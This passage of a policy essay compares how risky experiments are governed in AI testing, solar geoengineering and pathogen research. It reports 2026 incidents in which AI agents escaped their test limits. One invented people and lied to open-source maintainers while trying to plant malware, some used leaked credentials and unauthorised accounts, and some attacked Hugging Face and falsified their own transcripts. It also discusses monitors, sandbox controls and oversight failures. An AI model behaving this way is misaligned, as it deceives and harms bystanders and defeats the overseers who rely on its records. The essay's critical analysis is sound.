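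US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester was not satisfied with that explanation. In a letter to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, she called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked who at Meta could approve a test with reduced safeguards, whether the team had followed the company's approval rules, whether anyone had watched the test in real time, and when Meta had told the victim and the federal government. She wanted answers by 7 September, but it is unclear whether Meta gave any.

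### AISI: internet access without rules

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the misuse filters. The access did not result from a broken sandbox or a misunderstanding with a contractor. In the test, which began on 25 July, seven models attacked two simulated networks in 122 runs.

According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. They did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. They also did not forbid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought safety-trained models needed such instructions. In some runs AISI also set up the task wrongly, so that it looked impossible to the agent unless it went beyond the intended limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

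AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long effort to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. It invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it from one account, then supported the denial from another. A maintainer rejected the code.

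The other two actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission. It also reused a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Other agents followed instructions that an earlier agent had posted for them, much as OpenAI's agents had shared what they learned.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. This is fair if harm means lost data or damaged systems, though the maintainers still had to deal with fake colleagues invented by a stranger. Someone who was suspicious also ran the code in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI admits that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on people being careful.

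#### One hour, or three days?

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The testers began checking within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, when on-call staff let a run continue after an alert.

The hour is measured from the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The longest effort lasted more than a day, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. Before publishing its report the next day, it worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had interacted with.

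AISI admits the main mistake, which was that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used finer network controls in its other tests, so it knew how to restrict an agent's access. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July also gave it a reason to reconsider. The announcement included few details, but it prompted Anthropic to start checking its records on 23 July. AISI started a test with open internet access on 25 July.

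Willison (2026), the programmer who had reconstructed the AI Village emails, was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions. With the misuse filters also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI replies in its report that these settings were common practice among testers. That makes AISI look less careless than Willison suggests, but it also means that other testers' agents could have attacked real targets.

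### Was the common problem a lack of monitoring?

"You just don't test without monitoring," Martin told Scientific American. He is right about the Irregular tests, where nobody noticed the break-ins for months, and largely right about AISI, which had only general monitoring. But OpenAI's tools issued alerts on 27 June and 5 July, well before the agents reached Hugging Face, and its staff looked into both. OpenAI lacked a way to bring together what different teams knew and a clear rule about when to stop. It has since said that it needs clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve a restart.

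EcoHealth's grant for bat virus research required the researchers to stop if a virus grew beyond a set amount, although NIH failed to check. The published accounts of the AI tests describe no similar limit. On 5 July, a person had to decide without preset criteria whether an agent's takeover of an internal service was serious enough to keep the tests shut down.

### The case for running such tests

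AISI says in its defence that it exists to find this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely used. It had never seen an agent deceive real people so clearly without being told to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, called the test "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that AISI should have had proper monitoring from the start. Irregular also argues that the incidents show why rigorous testing is necessary.

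The finding is certainly valuable, but it does less to justify the method, because AISI was measuring hacking skill and had not expected the agents to turn on strangers. AISI made the discovery more by accident than through an experiment on deception. The bystanders would have faced the same risk if AISI had learned nothing.

US reviewers of pathogen research under P3CO had to ask whether a safer method could answer the same question. Here, a simulation might have partly done so. When Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model again took harmful actions. Anthropic is cautious about this evidence because a model may behave differently in a real environment. That possibility is the strongest argument for some realism, but it better supports giving agents limited access to a few real services whose owners have agreed, as the university did with ARTEMIS, than giving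 them the whole internet.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to saying that the agents "went rogue", because the phrase hides the choices people made. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Her point fits the Irregular tests best, where the models had at least been told to attack something. It fits less well where an agent invented people to deceive a maintainer, or where OpenAI's agents took over the company's own systems, because no one had asked for either.

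### Complaints about disclosure

OpenAI's first statement left out most of what other developers wanted to know. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the incident (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked for a detailed transcript. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, urged OpenAI to adopt "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI promised a technical report but did not set a date.

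Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did. Forlini found OpenAI's account notably less technical. It also omitted the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had clearly forbidden attacks on other systems. AISI and Anthropic have at least described what their instructions covered.

The more serious gap is in the outside review. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, which METR praised as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but not the message exchanges in May, the alert on 27 June or the response on 5 July. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of the earlier period, when people at the company could still have prevented the attack.

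Irregular faced similar complaints. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular's unsigned post gave few details of how it had fixed the problems. Anthropic released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but withheld the others to protect the victims. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it does not apply to OpenAI's missing instructions. AISI declined an interview with Scientific American.

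Blunt Rochester wants federal rules that would require developers to disclose such incidents and meet common standards for containing their tests. State officials have already acted. A group of Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week it published its report.

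## What changed before the AI tests resumed, and who checks?

AISI and Anthropic stopped some of their tests after the summer's incidents, chose what to fix, and decided for themselves when to start again. Outside investigators examined part of what had gone wrong, on terms agreed with the organisations they were investigating.

### AISI's two-month pause

AISI paused its highest-risk security tests and set three conditions for resuming them, which it promised to meet in its August incident report. First, it would control internet access more tightly, so that testers had to justify access instead of getting it by default. Second, it would add live monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Third, it would redesign its tests on the assumption that a capable model might exceed its instructions, and check that each task could be solved in the intended way.

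The need for the third condition was foreseeable. On 21 July, four days before the test that went wrong, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, helped AISI strengthen its systems and improve how it makes decisions about risk during tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that all three changes were in place and that most testing could resume that week. AISI called this the first phase, and more security work remained. The word "most" also implies that some tests were still on hold. In August, AISI had begun checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

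These conditions were clearer than those of the voluntary bird flu pause, but once again the people who wanted to resume work judged whether they had met them. AISI describes the NCSC's role as support, not approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does confirm one of the changes, that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests. Anthropic published it on 23 October alongside AISI's study of why Mythos 5 had attacked an open-source project.

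AISI is again testing models with their misuse filters off, and the models are now more capable. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results from AISI's hardest simulated network, which has strong security and no planted way in. The two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that misbehaved in July, never broke in.

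### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside organisations' security tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own security tests. Both had resumed by 31 August, when the company described its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, a new automatic monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal security tests to more strongly isolated environments.

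Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software, but models had exploited errors in how staff had set up some sandboxes. None of these errors had led to a break-in elsewhere, and Anthropic was still correcting them when it published the post.

The company had started a large security effort in April and at one point moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says that effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

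Anthropic has therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the same practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable.
- The prompt sets limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
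- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions, and ends the run if the model goes outside the agreed limits.

This list directly addresses the faults in the Irregular tests, but Anthropic does not describe any way to audit whether its partners keep these commitments.

Irregular reviewed the logs and disabled the test that had used a real company's name. It is expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree each test's setup with the customer in writing and to recheck invented names before every run. It gave no dates for any of this, or for the white paper on best practice it promised the rest of the industry.

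OpenAI withdrew the internal model that had led the attack, even from its own researchers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures.

OpenAI's monitoring has since had a tougher outside check than anything Anthropic or Irregular announced in August. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, before most of the incidents came to light, and also found weaknesses. These exercises show whether a monitor works, which a company's description of it cannot, but they don't show whether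 staff would stop a test when the monitor raised an alarm. Staff at OpenAI failed to do that on 27 June.

Anthropic's changes are more concrete than Irregular's because many were already in place when it announced them. Neither company named a person responsible for any change or set a deadline for the unfinished work. AISI did not set a deadline either, but it had said in advance what it would do before resuming its riskiest tests.

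### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, first to answer their questions and let them run more experiments, then to give them more transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw and the terms they worked under.

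Besides the transcripts, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another on an unauthorised message board. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These falsifications were small trials and easy to spot, but they are still worrying because transcripts are the main evidence in an investigation like this. There were too many transcripts for the three investigators to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

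OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could answer seven questions about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, says they could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, how well the company investigated it, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. They also could not run the withdrawn model. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

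The investigation is therefore good evidence about the agents and almost none about the company's mistakes or repairs.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

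METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that while drafting the report and negotiating over redactions, its staff were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but an accident investigator with a legal right of entry would not depend on such invitations.

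In July, METR had proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work, The Decoder reported. In September its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face attack and on how to anticipate similar incidents.

AISI and Anthropic each said in August that they planned to have METR review their incidents, though AISI was still working out the scope. It is unclear whether METR has finished either review. Anthropic found a fourth break-in while preparing for its review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed this break-in because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs.

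### What METR could tell from Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can also examine a company's general claim that its models are safe. In August, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

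Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mostly for a different reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is much less reassuring as a result, because it might not apply to the next model.

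The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, a finding that required private access. But they worked only from that document, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

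METR had much more access for two assessments, published on 5 November, of how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The review also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This time readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones, though some only vaguely. Readers can trust METR's judgement but cannot reproduce it from the published evidence. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but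 it had shown those reviewers little.

### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not exempt unreleased models. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

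But the law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and none of the break-ins in 2026 is known to have hurt anyone. Deception counts if a model uses it to try to get round its own developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might qualify, because they researched how to falsify their own records. Mythos 5's lies to the maintainers of an open-source project probably would not, because the maintainers were not its developer. Only developers have to report incidents, so a contractor like Irregular does not.

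New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so developers would report sooner but would not report many more cases. An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might catch poor containment, but only if the audit covers testing and happens before an accident.

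The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI looks broader. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But signing is voluntary, and the AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". Lawyers could argue either way about whether that exception covers a test that was meant to stay in a sandbox but got out.

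None of these measures requires a developer to get a public body's approval before running a dangerous test. The US government has developed its own tests of models' hacking abilities, but companies may decline to take part. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials finished the framework for these tests in early August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In Britain, AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help the industry develop standards and is not seeking to impose requirements.

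In November, Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that covers tests with reduced safeguards. It advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in restraint. It is written mainly for the senior leaders who still authorise tests within their own organisations.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would move some of this authority outside the companies. It calls for federal hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on laboratory biosafety levels, with required safeguards for each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. According to the proposal, outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong, which fairly describes METR's visits to OpenAI.

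### The cost of safer tests

Closing off the internet makes a security test less realistic, as Irregular and AISI both argue, so testers may underestimate what a model would let a criminal do. The developer could then release the model with weak safeguards, which would put far more people at risk than a test does.

Testers can often give agents partial internet access. AISI could have supplied the tools its agents needed without letting them write to strangers. Anthropic's practices allow internet access for some tests of unreleased models, if Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its limits.

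Researchers can also use simulations to answer some questions that once seemed to need real targets. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tried to plant malicious code in other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI had discovered this behaviour by accident in July, and simulations let it compare models without involving a real maintainer. To study a possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded or allowed cheating, and the model then attacked simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree.

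But an agent may recognise a simulation and behave better than it would elsewhere, or behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In April, AISI described a sandboxed agent that worked out which organisation was testing it. A simulation is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting exactly what a model would do to a real company.

Stricter precautions could also shut out independent evaluators. Live monitoring and long rehearsals take money and time, especially as ordinary monitoring tools work badly in hacking tests. METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, can probably manage, but a university group may not be able to. The rules also give developers more power over the people who test their products. Anthropic can pause outside tests of its unreleased models and has a say in which ones get internet access. A less scrupulous company could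 use safety as an excuse to keep out a critical evaluator.

These are reasons to make safe testing easier for small evaluators, but not to exempt them from the rules. If an agent steals a company's database, the harm is the same whether the tester was large or small. Independent evaluators can also be targets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. AISI has offered other testers free sandboxing tools since August 2025, which should lower the cost of containment, but the tools help only if testers keep the sandbox closed.

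## Can a threshold tell in advance which experiments need review?

A law requiring approval for dangerous AI tests would need a review threshold that could be applied before anyone knew the results. Researchers in all three fields have tried to set such a threshold, or at least to estimate the risk it would have to limit.

### Two lines for solar geoengineering

Parson and Keith (2013), in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, proposed two thresholds, set far apart. Edward Parson is a law professor, and David Keith, later one of SCoPEx's leaders, was already planning a stratospheric experiment. They measured experiments by radiative forcing, the change an experiment makes to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. They averaged this change over the whole planet and a full year, and expressed it in watts per square metre (W/m²).

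Scientists and governments would promise not to run, fund or permit any experiment above the high threshold of 0.01 W/m², at least for now. Parson explains in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013) that this is about a hundredth of the forcing people have already caused, and about the smallest change that a decade or so of monitoring could detect. The low threshold would be a millionth of a watt per square metre, 10,000 times smaller. Experiments below it could go ahead if they passed ordinary scientific review and obeyed environmental and safety law. Researchers would also have to announce their plans in a public registry, publish all their results, and follow the same best-practice rules in every country, so that nobody would gain by moving to one with laxer rules.

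*Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) lists possible experiments with figures that can be used to test this proposal. One is an early version of SCoPEx, which would have released 1 kg of sulphur in four week-long tests. It would have changed the energy balance by at most 0.1 W/m² over 10 square km, or 2.4 trillion joules in all. Spread over the Earth's surface for a year, that is about 0.00000000015 W/m², roughly 6,700 times below the low threshold, so the experiment would pass even if the estimate were badly wrong.

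Larger trials are harder to classify in advance. One proposal was to brighten clouds from a single ship in four tests of four weeks each. The same calculation gives between 0.3 and 3 millionths of a watt, a range that includes the low threshold. The result depends on how strongly the clouds respond, which is what the researchers would be trying to find out.

Another proposal, to spray 500 tonnes of sulphur from aircraft, would produce a forcing of between 0.0002 and 0.0008 W/m². (The range is wide because the total energy given in the paper is about four times what its own area, duration and forcing imply.) This is hundreds of times the low threshold but well below the high one, and Parson and Keith deliberately set no rule for experiments between the two. They thought experiments of that size would add little scientific value, so few people would want to run them. A year later, Keith's own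 list contained two, the sulphur test and a cloud test with several ships. The release in Reflective's roadmap, about 30,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, contains 30 times as much sulphur as the aircraft test. If forcing rises in proportion to the sulphur released, it would be between 0.006 and 0.024 W/m², which might exceed the high threshold.

A global average also hides local effects. The single-ship test could change the energy balance by 5 to 50 W/m² over 100 square km while it was running, far more than the stratospheric tests would anywhere. Keith and colleagues accept that no single measure captures an experiment's effects.

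### Why size does not settle the argument

The ethicist Clive Hamilton (2013), in *Geoengineering*, replied that Parson and Keith had measured the wrong thing. He raised the familiar concerns that research would build momentum towards use and weaken efforts to cut emissions, and neither effect depends on how much sunlight an experiment reflects. A few projects could together change the politics even if each stayed below the threshold.

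The cancelled trials suggest that Hamilton was right about what people object to. The 2021 SCoPEx flight would have carried no particles and SPICE would have sprayed water, so both would have scored zero. That would not have addressed the objections of the Saami Council or the groups that wrote to the British government.

Parson and Keith rejected regulating experiments by their purpose. Such a rule would restrict a geoengineering trial but not a physically identical study of clouds. It would be hard to enforce and would encourage researchers to disguise their purpose. E-PEACE avoided attention by not using the word "geoengineering", which suggests this worry was realistic. Parson and Keith also accepted that the public has a legitimate interest in even tiny trials. They meant the high threshold to assure the public that small experiments would not lead to full use without scrutiny.

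But a slide from small trials to large ones would have to pass through the middle range, where their proposal has no rule. Hamilton's solution, to set up governance before any research, has the opposite weakness, because it could delay a harmless measurement until governments agreed. A size threshold is a sensible way to decide which trials need a full environmental assessment, but not whether the research should lead to larger trials or deployment.

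### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

The amount released is a poor basis for a threshold with a virus, because a virus multiplies. A threshold for pathogen research would have to limit the chance of a pandemic instead. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), who supported the US funding pause, tried to calculate that chance in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied three numbers for a laboratory making bird flu viruses that spread easily.

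The yearly risk that one laboratory will cause a pandemic can be estimated by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the chance that somebody in the laboratory will catch the virus. US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest, had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. The second is the chance that an infected worker will start a global outbreak, for which estimates from various models ranged from 5% to 60%. The resulting risk is roughly 0.01% to 0.1% a year.

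The third number was the death toll. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If the virus spread as widely among the roughly 7 billion people alive when the paper was written, and killed 1% to 60% of those it infected, 17 million to 1.6 billion would die. (The paper as first published gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not match its own inputs.) Multiplying the deaths by the risk gives an average of about 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each laboratory-year, though nearly every year would have none and a very rare one would have millions.

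Ron Fouchier, who had made one of these viruses, used much of the same data and got a very different answer. He calculated in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015) that a laboratory like his, with ten workers, would start an outbreak less than once every 33 billion years. The table compares the two calculations step by step for one such laboratory.

| Step | 2014 estimate | 2015 reply | Difference |
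|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year in the US record | 0.2% | under 0.014% | 14 times |
| Closed cabinets, training, working in pairs | no change | divided by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | no change | cut by 65% | 2.9 times |
| Antiviral drugs after an accident | no change | cut by 80% | 5 times |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | none |
| Infected staff give off less virus | no change | divided by 100 | 100 times |
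| Quarantine | no change | divided by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | no change | divided by 2 | 2 times |
| Outbreaks per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million times |

Three of the factors Fouchier uses to lower his risk estimate are round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, which together lower it by a factor of 100,000. He admits that nobody knows how much safer his laboratory's precautions make it, and assumes a factor of at least 10. He also assumes that vaccinated and treated workers would give off a hundredth as much virus, and that a quarantined worker who had been exposed would meet at most one person instead of about 100. The vaccine and the drugs, whose effects had been measured in people, together lower the estimate by a factor of only about 14.

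#### Which inputs hold up?

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. Fouchier had started from a lower infection rate partly because none of the infections in the US record involved a virus. But the rate of viral infections could still be above zero. A standard rule puts the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by the length of the record, which for 2,044 laboratory-years is 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly below the original 0.2%.

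They also accused Fouchier of counting the same protection twice. Many workers in the US record had already been vaccinated or were treated promptly, so their infections happened despite those precautions. Based on published studies, they thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure, and the people who received dangerous material by mistake in the CDC's 2014 accidents would not have had the precautions Fouchier described.

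Fouchier also made some good points. His laboratory used airtight cabinets that an ordinary level 3 laboratory does not have, and the 2014 estimate did not account for them. Merler and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, note that none of the 11 laboratory infections reported in the United States between 2004 and 2010 spread to anyone else. This evidence is weaker than it looks because none of the 11 infections was flu.

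If he is right that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people, the experiment is less dangerous but also less useful as a warning of which natural viruses threaten people. In an example from Lipsitch and Inglesby, only a quarter of ferret-adapted viruses turn out to be dangerous to humans. The risk falls to a quarter of the earlier estimate, which is still very high, but a health agency that relied on the mutations to identify threats would be wrong three times out of four.

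Gryphon Scientific's risk study for the US government is probably the best guide to which estimate is closer. Gryphon expected an accidental infection in a US flu or coronavirus laboratory every 3 to 8.5 years, and expected about one in 250 of these infections to cause a pandemic, according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. That works out at one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. For the enhanced viruses alone, Gryphon put the chance of a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year for the whole country, as *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports. The 2014 estimate gave about the same upper figure for a single laboratory, so it was probably too high. Fouchier's estimate is much harder to believe, because according to Undark, SARS viruses alone had escaped from laboratories at least five times in about 20 years.

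Gryphon itself doubted that anyone could estimate the absolute risk properly, because data on human error are so sparse. That makes a probability threshold nearly useless. Suppose a rule required review for any laboratory with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic in a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is 100 times above that threshold, and Fouchier's highest is about 33,000 times below it, so people would mostly end up arguing about the inputs to the estimates.

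A limit for each laboratory would also fail to account for their combined risk. In 2017, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At the rates in the 2014 estimate, ten years of work in all 14 would carry a 1.4% to 13% chance of a pandemic. Hamilton made a similar complaint about geoengineering projects that are each too small to regulate.

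### Naming viruses or judging consequences

Regulators can avoid these calculations by listing the agents that need review, but a list misses new threats and can stop people from thinking about how dangerous an agent is. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe a CDC accident with H5N1 in which scientists based decisions on what the select agent rules required, when they should have considered the risk the material posed.

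A threshold based on expected consequences can cover a virus that nobody has thought of yet, but applying it requires the kind of judgement on which Fouchier and his critics disagreed widely. Under the 2026 US definition, for example, his ferret experiments would clearly count as making a virus more transmissible. But the definition also requires the virus to be capable of causing serious harm to society, and he could still argue that a virus adapted to ferrets is not.

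The 2014 pause combined the two approaches and covered mouse research that few people thought dangerous. It might have been less disruptive if officials had used the list of viruses only to choose which plans to send to a reviewer, who would judge the consequences. Researchers would have lost some time but kept their funding.

### AI thresholds are mostly about release

Of the 12 AI companies that had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, nine set capability thresholds in them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has promised to protect the model against theft and to add safeguards before releasing it.

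These thresholds rarely affect permission to test. OpenAI's policy goes further than most. At the level it calls "High", the company must have safeguards before release and suitable security during development. At "Critical", it must also limit the risk of severe harm during development, even for a model it never plans to release. That rule could in principle have covered an internal research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. But "Critical" means a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and a much less capable model can break into a company's servers.

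The thresholds lead companies to run risky tests, because a company has to test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. Seven of the 12 policies commit companies to tests designed to bring out everything a model can do, which is the usual reason for switching off the misuse filters.

The companies also disagree about where to set thresholds. For cyberattacks, most ask whether a model gives "significant" help to people with little expertise, or can carry out a whole attack by itself. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that its members have no shared definition of "significant". It also compares other kinds of threshold. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but does not always match the danger. The probability of harm matters most but is the hardest to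 estimate. Pathogen regulators face much the same choice between using a list, which is easy to check, and estimating risk, which nobody can do reliably.

### What the 2026 incidents say about rates

After the summer's incidents, testers could at least count how often agents had gone beyond their limits. In the AISI test, agents did so in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%).

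The other five models had no incidents in a total of 44 runs. By the rule for records with no events, their true rate could still be as high as 7%, so the test does not show that they were safer than Sol. The 21% is also less reliable than it looks, because AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly and some agents reused what an earlier one had left for them, so the nine runs with incidents were not independent.

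Anthropic's first review gives a far lower figure. It found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, but that does not mean its testing was 1,900 times more dangerous. The two organisations were counting different things:

- AISI counted any unsanctioned action aimed at outsiders, including lies and fake accounts, while Anthropic counted break-ins.
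- AISI gave every agent the open internet. Anthropic counted any run in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, including runs that gave the model little reason to try.
- AISI reviewed one set of 122 runs, partly by hand, while Anthropic's automated search missed the batch that contained the seventh run. That batch was outside the original count, so nobody can correct the rate by changing six to seven.

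OpenAI's incident does not fit either measure. About 58% of the agents on the unauthorised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they were working together.

A few trial runs also cannot prove that a set-up is safe. To be reasonably sure that break-ins happened less than once in 23,500 runs, a tester would need about 70,000 runs without one, and those runs would themselves be the dangerous experiment. The result would apply only to the models tested, which the developer might replace within months.

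### When the experiment measures the trigger

The property that should trigger a review is often the one the researchers want to measure, as in the ferret studies. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that nobody could know beforehand whether the new virus would be less deadly, or whether existing vaccines and drugs would work against it. Fouchier's team had to make the virus to find out. AISI also had to run its test to learn that an agent would deceive strangers.

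A threshold is easier to apply to a small aerosol release, because researchers can weigh the material and the margin of safety is very large. But people are arguing about a different number from the one researchers can calculate.

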